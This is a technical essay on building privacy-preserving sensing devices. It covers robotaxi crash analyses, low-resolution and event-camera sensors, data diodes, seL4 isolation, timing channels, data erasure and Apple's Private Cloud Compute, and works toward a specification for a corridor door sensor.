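How long the system must retain positions depends on the sensor's accuracy. Suppose the sensor locates a person with a typical error of 20 cm. Two positions taken a tenth of a second apart give her speed with a typical error of about 2.8 m/s, which is too large to be useful if she is walking at 1.4 m/s. With positions a second apart, the error falls to about 0.28 m/s. A builder who needs to know which way people are walking should allow a retention window of around a second or use a more accurate sensor. The positions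 can stay on the sensing side, and only the conclusion, such as "someone will be in the doorway", has to reach the controls.

### A misplaced collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) released an analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent in a filing with California's utilities regulator. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that the data was complete, but its account of the second movement reflects poorly on Cruise.

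The first impact may have been unavoidable, because the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, when the pedestrian had only just landed in its lane. The dragging had a different cause. After detecting a collision, the software used its record of where nearby objects had been just before the impact to work out which part of the car had been hit. The pedestrian was lying on the road, too low for the laser sensors to pick up more than one raised leg, and the recorded position was wrong. The software therefore classified a frontal collision as a side collision.

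The car's response to a side collision was to pull over into the outermost lane, whereas a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map ruled out stopping there. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then drove forward at up to 7.7 mph. The woman's feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera the whole time, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never tracked them.

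Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, which could increase the risk of injury. In a later document on its investigation, NHTSA quotes Cruise's explanation that this could happen after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path.

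Cruise's software tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her and did not delete its history the way Uber's had, but it lost her true position when it mattered most. A reliable memory that someone had just fallen in front of the car would probably have kept the car still, although Exponent did not test this. But the accident is also a warning against trusting memory, because the software used an inaccurate record to interpret a real impact, while a car with no record and a rule to stay put after hitting anything would not have dragged her.

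Object labels also mattered less in the Cruise car than in the Uber car. The Cruise car's label for the pedestrian kept changing too, but Exponent found that this did not contribute to the dragging, because the collision software treated everything that wasn't a motor vehicle or other large object as a pedestrian. Uber's finer labels did harm because each one led to a different prediction. A firewall can probably discard labels with little harm if the objects they distinguish all call for the same action, but discarding position is riskier.

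Koopman and Widen judge Cruise more harshly, calling it highly problematic to move a car that has just hit someone before finding out where that person is. Their paper also describes a robotaxi that drove into the back half of an articulated bus. The car's sensors had detected that half, but its software ignored it and tracked the front half.

### Local devices that need no model

Someone who favours simple machines could reply that these accidents happened because the cars depended on elaborate models, and that a few local safety devices would have done better. The Cruise accident partly supports this argument. The car finally made an immediate stop 5.8 seconds after the first contact, when a check on wheel speeds detected that one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The check needed no information about the pedestrian, although the stop came far too late to spare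 her.

A better candidate was the emergency braking system that Volvo had fitted to Uber's car at the factory. Uber switched it off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation, which assumed perfect sensors, is good evidence for an independent second system. It is weaker evidence for doing without a model, because Volvo's system still has to detect a pedestrian and determine that she is on a collision course.

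A device with no model of its surroundings works when it can sense at least as far ahead as the machine needs to stop. A door moving at 30 cm a second stops within 1.5 cm if it slows at 3 m/s², so a soft edge a few centimetres deep is enough. Uber's car needed about 42 metres to stop. A bumper can't reach that far, and a sensor with that range will detect many things that will be gone by the time the car arrives. The system has to predict which ones will still be there, so it needs a model of its surroundings.

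Local devices can also fail because they measure a substitute for the fact that matters. Thomas (2018) uses the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that crashed on landing in Warsaw in 1993. Its software enabled the braking equipment based on measurements at the landing gear, such as whether each main strut carried 6.3 tons and whether the wheels were turning at 72 knots or more. These measurements normally show that an aircraft is on the ground, but this one landed one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels skimmed over the water on the wet runway. The wheel brakes did not work for four seconds or the reverse thrust for nine, by which point the aircraft was 1,525 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had operated as designed, and Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

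Finally, the device's response must itself be safe. Stopping is usually the obvious choice, but robotaxis that stop when they can't cope have blocked emergency crews. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74, according to Koopman and Widen. None definitively led to anyone being harmed, but each took up the crews' time or attention. A builder should therefore put the device's stop command through the same hazard analysis as any other command.

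The corridor's contact strip does well on these tests. The door is slow, contact is close to the fact that matters, and a stopped door leaves a gap that someone can usually push wider. But the strip is still a sensor connected to the acting side, and a controller that monitors the motor can detect when the motor has stopped early. The builder has to declare that signal and count it as leakage, even if it adds only a few bits on most days. With the strip guarding against crushing, the presence bit mainly determines when the door opens, so a five-second interval may leave someone waiting in front of it for five seconds.

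## Discarding data at the sensor

The safest time to discard information about a corridor is before any device has recorded it. Deleting a recording works only if the deletion runs every time and nobody tampers with the deletion software. Information the sensor never measured doesn't need to be deleted, and no later software can recover it from the sensor's output, by the data processing inequality. However, some sensors leave out much less than they appear to.

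### Sensors that measure very little

A passive infrared sensor, the kind that switches on many outdoor lights, contains a material that produces a small voltage when the heat falling on it changes. Someone walking past causes a pulse, but the signal soon goes flat if they stand still. Software can change how large a pulse has to be to count as a person, but it can't detect a stationary person from a flat signal.

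*PepDeTech* (Luder, Ndozi and Magno, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much accuracy that loses. The researchers ran several counting algorithms on the same frames from a depth sensor, with up to five people in view. An algorithm that counted only what had recently moved closer to the sensor was right in 20.9% of frames, while one that compared each frame with a stored view of the empty room was right in 53.0%. In a meeting room, the motion-based count was nearly two people short on average, because people sat down and stopped moving. These figures indicate the kind of error to expect from an infrared motion detector but not its size, because a depth sensor works differently and counting people is harder than detecting that someone is there.

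Using a stored view of the empty room might also avoid the corridor sensor's memory problem. Luder and colleagues record at least 16 frames while nobody is there and never update them, so a person who sits still cannot fade into the background, and the stored view contains no data about later visitors. The drawback is that the view becomes outdated when furniture moves. In an office where people had moved chairs and black surfaces absorbed the sensor's light, the same algorithm was right in only 22.7% of frames. A heat array would also need recalibrating whenever the corridor got much warmer or colder.

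A heat array measures the temperature of each patch in front of it, so it can detect someone who isn't moving. If the corridor's eight-by-eight array covers an area 3.5 metres across, each pixel covers about 44 cm, roughly the width of a person's shoulders, which is too coarse for any software to find a face. Luder and colleagues list earlier results for arrays of this size beside those for other sensors.

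| Sensor | Year | Task | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat array, 8×8 | 2017 | Counting people through a doorway | 93% |
| Radar | 2021 | Counting people through a doorway | 98% for one person, 65% for five |
| Heat array, 8×8 | 2023 | Counting people in each frame | 55.7% to 82.7% (balanced accuracy) |
| Depth sensor, 54×42 | 2026 | Counting people in view | 53.0% exact, 83.6% within one person |

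The tasks and measures differ too much for a ranking, and the older figures are mainly of historical interest. But they suggest that a builder who needs only a yes-or-no answer can use very few pixels.

"Heat array" is too loose a term for a specification, though. *TaFall* (2026) detects falls with a $10 array of 80×62 pixels, more than 77 times as many as the corridor sensor has and enough to follow a person's rough posture. *A computer vision-based model for occupancy detection using low-resolution thermal images* (2025) reports that its accuracy drops when people turn their heads or hide their faces, so its "low-resolution" images evidently showed something of the face. A contractor who replaced a broken corridor sensor with a cheap, higher-resolution one could undo the protection without changing the software. The specification should therefore state the number of pixels and the area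 each one covers.

### A picture from a single light reading

Phones and tablets adjust the brightness of the screen with an ambient light sensor, which gives only one number at a time. In *Imaging privacy threats from an ambient light sensor*, Liu, Wornell and colleagues (2024) took pictures with one of these sensors by using the screen as a controlled light source.

They placed a mannequin's head about 12 cm from a 17.3-inch Samsung tablet and put a hand on the screen. The tablet displayed a known series of black-and-white patterns. Light from each pattern bounced off the face and back to the sensor, except where the hand blocked it, so each reading depended on how much of the pattern the hand covered. The problem has the form

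y = Q(Ax + b)

where x is the unknown image, each row of A is a pattern, b is noise and Q rounds the result to a whole number of lux, the unit of illumination. An image of 32×32 pixels has 1,024 unknowns and needs about as many measurements. Each measurement took two patterns, a design and its negative, and at two patterns a second the whole series took 17 minutes. An algorithm with a neural network for removing noise then recovered the image. All five fingers of a cardboard hand were visible, as were the thumb, forefinger and little finger of a real one.

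Liu and colleagues cut the time to 3.3 minutes per image by using faster patterns and half the measurements, but this is still far slower than a real gesture. They also replaced the patterns with a modified *Tom and Jerry* clip, which someone might watch without suspecting anything, but that took 68 minutes and required replacing the head with a white surface. They recovered a mannequin's face only by using a larger monitor and replacing the light sensor with a sensitive camera. The attack works, but it isn't yet a practical way to spy on anyone.

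Its main lesson for a firewall is that what a sensor can reveal depends on what else the machine controls. If the acting side controls the corridor lights and receives light readings through the gate, an intruder has the two things this attack requires.

The attack failed when the sensor's readings had only 16 possible values. Liu and colleagues recommend rounding readings to steps of 10 lux, taking at most five a second, and moving the sensor to the side of the device. According to Olejnik, a privacy researcher, browsers now require permission before a website can read the light sensor. Rounding in software and asking for permission both leave the full reading available to anyone who controls the operating system, whereas moving the sensor does not depend on software.

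### Optics that blur or scramble the scene

An out-of-focus camera lens can discard fine detail by spreading the light from each point over many pixels, until the detail is weaker than the sensor's noise. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) covers fixed designs of this kind and later ones in which engineers train the optics together with a neural network, so that the camera hides faces but still supports a chosen task. It also describes cameras with only 16×12 pixels, too few for face recognition.

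Lian, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Imaging for Privacy-Preserving Visual Sensing*, give an upper limit on the information that passes through such optics. They split the scene into components, which for a blurring lens run roughly from broad shapes to fine detail:

I(x; y) ≤ Σ ½ log₂(1 + sᵢ²Pᵢ/σ²)

Here x is the scene, y is the recorded image, sᵢ is how strongly the optics transmit component i, Pᵢ is that component's power in the scene, and σ² is the noise power. If a component's power at the sensor is 100 times the noise, that component can carry at most 3.3 bits. If blurring makes sᵢ 100 times smaller, its power at the sensor falls by a factor of 10,000 and the limit drops to about 0.007 bits.

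Averaging frames can reverse this for anything that stays still. If the noise is independent from frame to frame, averaging 10,000 frames cuts its power by a factor of 10,000 and brings the limit back to 3.3 bits. Collecting that many frames takes about 17 minutes at ten frames a second. Blur protects someone walking past much better than it protects a notice on the wall. A short retention window helps, because nobody can average frames that the machine has discarded.

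Scrambling a scene is less secure than blurring it, although the result may look less like a picture. A lensless camera has a patterned mask in place of a lens, so each pixel collects light from many parts of the scene. People can't recognise the scene in the output, but it still contains the detail. *Encryption and Authentication with a Lensless Camera Based on a Programmable Mask* (2025) reconstructs recognisable images from this output by using the point spread function, the pattern that a single point of light makes on the sensor. An attacker might get this pattern from a leak or work it out by showing the camera chosen scenes. The paper proposes a mask that the owner can reprogram after a leak, which protects later images but not the ones an attacker has already copied.

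Lian and colleagues built a camera that changes its optics at random for every frame. It encrypts the settings and sends them separately, so an authorised person can reconstruct chosen frames later. The test scenes were photographs of faces projected in a laboratory. The attackers tried general deblurring methods, then tried to infer the settings from a bright point in the scene. Finally, they trained neural networks on 10,304 pairs of scrambled and clear images. A real attacker would need access to the camera to collect such pairs.

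Of the attacks, the networks did best. To measure how much identity survived, the researchers tested whether a face-recognition system could tell images of the same person from images of different people, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The score was 0.91 with the correct settings and 0.67 for the best attack. The 0.67 covers only images in which a face detector accepted what the attack had recovered, so it overstates the leakage across all images. But each attack used one frame at a time, and an intruder in a real building could combine many frames of the same scene.

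Fixed optics suit a knowledge firewall because even authorised users cannot recover the missing detail, which Lian and colleagues count as a drawback. The changing optics keep the detail and protect it with a secret, which a firewall would have to delete. Even without the secret, an intruder might get clear future frames by turning the scrambling off, as the researchers did to take reference images with the same equipment. According to the paper, counting people also works directly on the scrambled images, but a builder who only wants a count has little reason to accept the extra risk.

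### Cameras that record only changes

Each pixel in an event camera reports a change in brightness instead of the brightness itself. It produces an event when

|log I(t) − log I(t − Δt)| ≥ C

where I is the brightness, Δt is the time since the pixel's last event and C is a threshold. The event contains the pixel's position, the time to the microsecond, and whether the brightness rose or fell. A fixed event camera produces very little data from an empty corridor, and a person who stands perfectly still soon drops out of it.

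Researchers used to assume that event data was private because it looks like scattered dots. According to the 2025 review *Event-based Solutions for Human-centered Applications*, neural networks that convert events into ordinary images have undermined that assumption. Adding up the changes recorded at a pixel shows how its brightness varied, leaving mainly the starting brightness and the changes too small to trigger an event unknown. A network can estimate much of this missing information from what it has learned about other images.

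Müller, Kocsis and Stache (2026), in *Generative Anonymization in Event Streams*, used a robot arm to move an event camera in front of people reading short texts. They converted the events to greyscale video and used a recognition network to compare the faces. Two recordings of the same person had an average similarity of 0.713, where 1 is a perfect match. Replacing the faces with synthetic ones reduced similarity to the original to 0.118. These figures show that identity survives the conversion, but without a score for pairs of different real people, they don't show how often a system would recognise someone.

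Faces can be recognized without a picture. *EventFace* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapted an ordinary face-recognition network to event data, using recordings of 100 people, and tested it on 31 others. From a fifth of a second of events, the network picked the right person 94.19% of the time. When deciding whether two recordings showed the same person, it had an equal error rate of 5.35%, meaning that it accepted 5.35% of the pairs that didn't match and rejected 5.35% of the pairs that did.

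The conditions suited the network, because people sat or stood 30 to 50 cm from the camera, nodding or shaking their heads, and there were only 31 people to choose from. A ceiling camera in a corridor would get far less detail. In poor light, however, event data identified people better than ordinary images did, so in a dim corridor the supposedly private event camera may reveal more than an ordinary one. In a test with 11 people, pairs from the same person had an average similarity of 0.51 with event data and 0.27 with ordinary images, while pairs from different people scored about 0.15 with both.

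Software can disguise event data after capture. *AnonyNoise* (2024) notes that earlier methods aimed to stop people from recognising faces, but neural networks could still identify those faces. It adds noise designed to stop the networks as well. But anyone who can change the software can leave the noise out.

### Processing inside the sensor chip

Some image sensors contain the processor that analyses the image. Sony (2020) announced two models that stack a 12.3-megapixel sensor on a logic chip with its own AI processor and memory. The logic chip can run an object-recognition network in 3.1 milliseconds and send out only the result. *Exploiting In-Sensor Computing for Energy-Efficient Earth Observation* (2026) uses one of these models, the IMX500, to send the host computer classifications but no images.

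The complete image still exists inside the chip, and a setting determines whether it leaves. Sony lists full images among the outputs users can choose, and advertises that users can rewrite the AI model, for example to switch a shop's camera from mapping where customers gather to identifying how they behave. According to Raspberry Pi's *AI Camera*, the guide to a product based on the IMX500, the chip loads its software every time the camera starts and produces a stream of images alongside the results. Programmers can also retrieve the image the AI model receives for debugging.

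Someone with physical access to the sensor may be able to read the image off the chip's internal lines without changing any settings. *Lightweight True In-Pixel Encryption with FeFET Enabled Pixel Design for Secure Imaging* (2026) points out that pixel values normally travel along these lines unencrypted, and proposes encrypting them inside each pixel. This makes the image harder to intercept, but anyone with the key can still recover all of it.

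The depth sensor that Luder and colleagues built has a similar weakness, but its limited battery life is an unusual safeguard. In normal use, the device takes one measurement every 30 seconds, broadcasts a count of people as an 8-bit number, and cuts the sensor's power between measurements. In setup mode, it transmits raw frames. An intruder could switch modes, but running the sensor continuously would drain the battery in 28.7 hours instead of 60 days, and someone would probably notice.

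Reducing the number of wires doesn't prevent misuse either. The person detector that Warden and colleagues propose has one signal pin, but different software could use that pin to send a picture one bit at a time. At a million bits a second, an uncompressed 12.3-megapixel image with 10 bits per pixel would take about two minutes. At the corridor's rate of one bit every five seconds, the same image would take more than 19 years and a frame from the heat array 64 minutes. The slow rate helps only if hardware outside the sensor enforces it.

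### Buffers that overwrite themselves

A voice assistant waiting for its wake word captures all the sound that reaches the microphone but keeps only the last few seconds, in a circular buffer where each new sample replaces the oldest. A small detector checks the sound for the wake word, and when it finds a match, the device passes on the buffered sound and whatever follows. Two seconds of sound, at 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample, take up 64 kilobytes.

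Even a very accurate detector makes mistakes, because it checks so often. Suppose it checks ten times a second and finds a false match once in a million checks. It will start recording by mistake about six times a week, and each time it will pass on two seconds of speech before the match. A stricter threshold reduces these mistakes but makes the device miss more genuine requests.

A detector may also retain information for longer than its buffer holds sound. If it processes sound as it arrives, it may carry forward an internal state that, like the corridor sensor's running average, can depend on sounds that have already left the buffer. Separately, overwriting may not fully erase the old samples from memory.

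A software change can completely remove the protection a buffer provides by copying each sample before the next one replaces it. A separate detector chip with very little memory makes this harder, but a voice assistant must still send speech to the main processor after the wake word, and an intruder can use the same route. A buffer therefore depends more on trusting the software than any other way of discarding data early does.

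### Choosing between a physical limit and a setting

A builder should judge a sensor by the most that any software could extract from it, including software that averages thousands of frames or flashes any lights the machine controls. If the builder can accept that, ordinary software can do the rest of the filtering. Otherwise, the limit has to be physical, such as fewer pixels, a fixed lens or a different position for the sensor.

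A physical limit is also easier to check than software, which needs a new audit after every update. An inspector can look up the number of pixels in a heat-sensing array, and no update will increase it.

A physical limit is hard to adjust when needs change. Suppose the owner of a building with 500 doors discovers that the heat arrays miss people in thick coats. If better software can't separate these people from the background, someone has to visit every door and fit a new sensor. With programmable cameras, the owner could install an improved model overnight, but could just as easily install one that recognises staff. This makes it hard to offer the flexibility without weakening the protection.

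A builder can reduce the cost by testing how much detail the task needs before installing the sensor. The builder tries a detailed sensor with volunteers, reduces the detail until the task starts to fail, and then buys hardware that captures slightly more than that minimum. The trial should include people who wear thick coats, use wheelchairs or stand still, because accommodating them later may mean replacing the sensor.

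A passive infrared sensor might be enough in the corridor. It would detect anyone who walked up to the door, but the contact strip would stop the door only after it touched someone standing motionless in the doorway, and someone waiting in front of a closed door might have to wave to open it. The heat array avoids both problems, but it produces 64 temperature readings ten times a second. Most builders would probably accept that if the worst an intruder could do with the readings is follow warm patches along a corridor.

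## Isolating the acting side and erasing what was sensed

A heat array measures 64 temperatures ten times a second. The builder must let only the one permitted bit from these readings reach the door controls, and must delete every copy of the readings on time.

For both isolation and erasure, making something impossible is stronger than forbidding it. AI Engineer's notes from a 2025 developer conference illustrate this with SSH, the standard program for logging in to a distant server. Telling administrators not to use SSH leaves a way into the server that removing SSH would close. Similarly, a machine without a disk can't save anything to disk, whatever its software does.

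### Links that carry data one way

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. A common type is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so even an intruder who controls all its software can't send anything back.

Military networks use data diodes to bring ordinary data into a secret network without letting secrets out. A knowledge firewall has to point the diode the other way, from the protected data towards the machine that must not have it, because the door needs some input from the sensing side. The diode therefore doesn't limit what the sensing side sends, and would let whole frames through if the processor sent them.

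With a one-way link, the acting side can't send commands to the sensor. An intruder who has taken over the door controller can't use the link to load new software onto the sensor or switch it into a mode that transmits raw frames, like the setup mode of Luder and colleagues' people counter.

The sender also never finds out whether a message arrived. Most network software depends on acknowledgements, but the corridor sensor can do without them because it sends a new bit every five seconds. An optocoupler, a small light source and detector sealed in one package, can replace the fibre for well under a dollar. The two sides also need separate power supplies, or the controller might measure how hard the processor is working from small dips in the voltage.

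### Two sides on one chip

When a machine has no room for two computers, software called a hypervisor can divide one computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) used a single chip to run a neural network under Linux in one virtual machine and the safety-critical controls in another.

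The design was tested on a pendulum that a motorised arm has to keep upright. The network proposes a motor command every 4 milliseconds. A monitor checks how close the pendulum is to falling and, if necessary, switches to a simpler controller that can still recover it. Sending the measurements to the network and getting a command back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds over 10,000 samples, so even the slowest command arrived just within the 4 milliseconds available.

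The purpose of this design is to protect the motor from an unreliable network, so it is not a knowledge firewall. The control side reads the sensors itself and passes the measurements to the network. It also sends a running record of the pendulum's state to a PC. The design allows the monitor to read the network's internal values, which could reveal far more than a sensible gate would let through. To reuse the design as a firewall, a builder would have to connect the sensors only to the network's virtual machine and remove the control side's channel to that machine and its link to the PC.

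The channel between the virtual machines is worth copying, though. It holds only one message, and each new message replaces the last, so old ones don't accumulate. The monitor also checks that the message is recent to detect when Linux has missed a deadline.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The separation is no more reliable than the software that enforces it. A separation kernel is a small operating-system core that divides a computer into partitions and lets information pass between them only through declared channels. The kernel with the strongest evidence that it does this is probably seL4. In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code enforce a form of noninterference that allows for declared channels.

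The proof assumes that all the software in the partitions is malicious and works together, and that the attacker knows the kernel's code and settings. Even then, the software cannot read or infer the contents of a partition through memory, processor registers or the kernel's own data, unless the declared policy allows it.

Some of the leaks that the proof uncovered surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when its last access token disappears, so one partition could find out whether another still held a token. Murray and colleagues avoided this by requiring the system to keep, out of every partition's reach, a spare copy of each token that crosses a partition boundary, so that the last token never disappears.

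The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The hardware, the compiler, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code all work correctly.
- The computer has one processor, and the kernel responds only to interrupts from its timer.
- No device uses direct memory access, which lets hardware write to memory without going through the processor.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues later described a further proof that the kernel's binary code matches the C code, which removes most of the need to trust the compiler. The ban on direct memory access is harder to accommodate, because cameras normally deliver their images that way. Without direct memory access, the processor has to copy every pixel itself, which is trivial for a heat array that produces 96 bytes per frame but a serious burden for video.

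Redoing the proof for a modified kernel would take a lot of effort. The information-flow work took about 51 person-months, on top of 25 person-years for an earlier proof that the kernel meets its specification. A builder should use seL4 unmodified and put any special features in the partitions.

The proof also leaves out timing channels. If two partitions share a cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data, software on the sensing side can fill it or leave it alone, and software on the acting side can tell which by timing its own memory accesses. A partition can also delay the next one by starting a request to the kernel just before its turn ends. Murray and colleagues suggest emptying or dividing the cache and refusing late requests, but they doubt that anyone can eliminate timing channels on modern commodity hardware.

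Members of the seL4 group later combined several of these measures under the name "time protection". They gave each partition its own copy of the kernel and made every switch between partitions take a fixed time. This closed or narrowed the channels they tested, but some processors had no way to clear all of their internal state. Two cheap chips share no cache, so they are a better choice than one chip and a hypervisor if the device has room for both.

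### Messages with no spare room

Once the isolation works, the gate determines how much information gets through. Its schema, the list of permitted messages, should allow only one way to write each message. Text formats are risky because they usually allow many ways to write the same fact. For example, ten optional spaces can carry ten hidden bits in a message meant to carry one.

Numbers can carry just as much unnecessary information. The controller only needs to know whether to open the door, but if the corridor sensor sent its confidence that someone is there as a 32-bit number, the gate would pass up to 552,960 bits a day, enough for 720 complete frames from the heat array.

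Checking each message against the schema won't catch data hidden in a valid message. A better gate reads the message, works out which permitted value it represents, and creates a new message from scratch, so oddities in the original's spacing or voltage are not passed on.

The gate also has to control when each message arrives. In the pendulum experiment, the round trip varied by about 3,700 microseconds. If a sender could choose its delay within that range and a receiver could measure it to the microsecond, each message could carry nearly 12 extra bits. To prevent this, the gate has to hold each new value until it is due. Telling the controller to read messages only at fixed times isn't enough, because a hijacked controller could check constantly.

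If the processor sends no message, the gate should send the safest permitted one, which in the corridor is a 1. Silence then has the same effect as a 1, so it can't serve as a third message and gives a dishonest processor no option it didn't already have.

### Where copies survive

Data can still pile up on the sensing side when the acting side is isolated. *single question* (2025), a blog post about private AI servers, gives part of the list of rules a builder needs: user data must not end up on disks or in snapshots or crash dumps, and nobody may reuse it for training or log analysis.

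| Place | How sensor data gets there | Best prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Buffers | The sensor's driver holds several frames in case the software falls behind | Hold one frame and overwrite it |
| Caches and graphics memory | The hardware keeps recent data nearby for speed | Clear them between tasks |
| Swap files | The operating system moves idle memory to disk | Have no disk, or turn swapping off |
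| Crash dumps | The operating system saves a failed program's memory | Turn dumps off |
| Logs | Programmers record values to find a fault | Allow only a fixed list of entries |
| Telemetry | The device reports its condition to the manufacturer | Have no network connection |
| Backups and snapshots | Another system copies the whole disk or virtual machine | Keep sensor data off anything it copies |
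| Training sets | Engineers save difficult cases to improve the detector | Record volunteers on separate equipment |

Many of these copies appear only when something goes wrong or memory runs short, so a test of normal operation will miss them. An auditor has to crash the software on purpose and then search for what it left behind.

Graphics memory is easy to overlook. In 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program recover data that another had left in a graphics processor. An attacker on the same machine could use it to read a language model's answers to another user. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) reported that Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable that June.

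A setting can also undo careful programming. Apple's *Recording Private Data in the System Log* (2022) explains how developers can install a configuration file that makes private data appear in the system log. The file affects everything the system logs, not just messages from the developer's own app.

Data in training sets lasts longest, because a model can retain information about it in its weights after the engineers delete the files. But Trail of Bits warns that engineers with restricted logs may not notice that a model's inputs have changed and its accuracy has dropped. If the corridor sensor deletes every frame and starts missing people in thick coats, its owner will have no frames to examine and will have to reproduce the problem with volunteers.

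### Three ways to erase

Overwriting replaces the data with zeros or noise. It works well in a simple processor's memory if the overwrite actually runs, but compilers often remove writes to memory that the program never reads again, such as a final overwrite. Overwriting is less reliable on flash storage, which usually puts new data in a fresh location to spread the wear and leaves the old data in place for a while. It also misses any copy the programmer didn't know about.

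Cutting the power clears working memory without anyone having to find the copies. But ordinary computer memory can hold readable data for seconds after the power goes, and for minutes if someone chills the chips first. Confidential computing reduces this risk because, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, it encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when it is needed for a computation. Cutting the power doesn't erase a disk, and a backup battery can keep the system powered.

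Destroying an encryption key immediately makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, including copies in unexpected places. Anjuna's *Security overview of an AMD SEV Confidential VM’s ephemeral disk* describes a temporary disk whose key exists only in a virtual machine's encrypted memory. Restarting the machine discards the key, and even the same machine can't read the disk afterwards. Until then, the running software can read the whole disk. The method fails if a copy of the key survives elsewhere, and it doesn't affect copies that software made after decrypting the data.

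Encrypted data that remains after its key is destroyed still fails the strict test for persistence. A builder who accepts destroying the key as erasure should therefore say so in the specification and state how long the encryption must resist attack.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute, or PCC, is the best-documented large system designed to keep no user data. It runs requests for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's phones and computers, that are too demanding for the device. Apple promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that the servers use a person's data only to answer the request and retain none of it afterwards, even for debugging.

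The phone first checks evidence that the servers are running software on a public list. It then encrypts the request so that only a small group of those servers can read it. An outside company relays the request to hide the phone's internet address, and Apple's routing equipment can read only limited details, such as which model the request needs. The server has to decrypt the request to answer it. In 2024 Trail of Bits judged that computing directly on encrypted data was still too slow for this work.

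The protections after decryption differ in strength.

| Promise | Enforced mainly by | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the data disk after a restart | Hardware, which creates a new random key at each restart and never saves it | Data stays readable until the restart |
| Only approved code runs | Hardware, which checks Apple's signature | Approved code can contain mistakes |
| Request data disappears after the answer | Software, which deletes it and periodically replaces the memory areas it used | Deletion can miss a copy |
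| Only specified logs leave the server | Software, which has no general logging system | The permitted logs can reveal too much |
| Staff cannot log in | Software, which includes no remote login or debugging tools | Apple could approve a version that has them |
| Apple uses requests only to answer them | Policy, which decides what software Apple approves | Apple could change the policy |

The hardware makes the software promises more credible, because nobody can quietly replace the deletion code on a running server. But it cannot make that code correct, and between restarts the promise to keep nothing depends on software.

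Outsiders can check some of the policy. Apple publishes the software within 90 days of listing it, so a version that allowed staff to log in would eventually become public. But people may use a version for weeks before anyone outside Apple examines it. Trail of Bits also noted that Apple controls the keys behind the evidence that phones check. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* concludes that users can't fully verify any such service today and still have to trust the provider.

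Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reports that in 2026 a researcher using Apple's test environment diverted logs that included the length of each request and the app that sent it, but not its text. *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Could Let Attackers Write Files as Root* (The Space Lab, 2026) says Apple fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-20685, in release 5E290.3, and found no public evidence that anyone had used it against real users. Because such logs reveal information about requests even without their text, they still need a limit on how many bits they can carry.

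On 8 June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would run in Google's data centres as well as on Apple's own hardware, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the five original requirements still apply, but that NVIDIA graphics processors, Intel processors and a Google security chip now help to meet them. The inference software, which runs the AI model, restarts after a short time, and a separate virtual machine holds the keys.

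Apple also said the Google servers would gain the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview, so the 2024 design is weak evidence of how well those servers protected data at first. In July, Apple added a notice for features that send data to Google Cloud, according to *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026).

The phone keeps records too. SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually* explains that iOS 27, whose new version of Siri uses PCC, lets people export a report of the requests their phone has sent. This is useful to the phone's owner, but anyone who judged PCC by its servers alone would miss the copy on the phone.

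PCC is a better model for erasing what was sensed than for limiting what reaches the acting side. Its answers can contain anything the AI model worked out from the request, and the phone may act on them. A corridor sensor can be much stricter because its answer is one bit.

### A specification for the corridor sensor

The corridor device can use separate chips, which avoids the need for a hypervisor. It has no network connection, and the two sides have separate power supplies.

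| Part | What it holds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Heat array, 8×8 pixels | The current frame | 0.1 seconds |
| Processor with 8 kilobytes of working memory | Five frames and the result | Less than 2 seconds |
| Reference memory | Temperatures in the empty corridor | Until a technician replaces them |
| Gate, a simple counter with its own clock | One bit | 5 seconds |
| Door controller | The latest bit | 5 seconds |
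| Contact strip and power switch | A timer that keeps the motor off | 30 seconds |

The reference memory replaces the running average that caused trouble earlier. A technician records the reference while the corridor is empty, and a key switch physically prevents changes at other times. To allow for warm days, the processor subtracts each frame's median temperature before comparing the frame with the reference. It may still mistake a radiator that comes on later for a person, but that error only keeps the door open.

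Just before each five-second mark, the processor sends the gate 50 pulses for a 1 (someone is there) or 100 for a 0 (nobody is). The gate counts the pulses and turns an optocoupler's light off for a 1 or on for a 0. It treats any other count as a 1 and turns on a fault lamp on its own case, where a person can see it but the door controller can't detect it. The lamp goes out at the next valid message, so it keeps no record of past faults.

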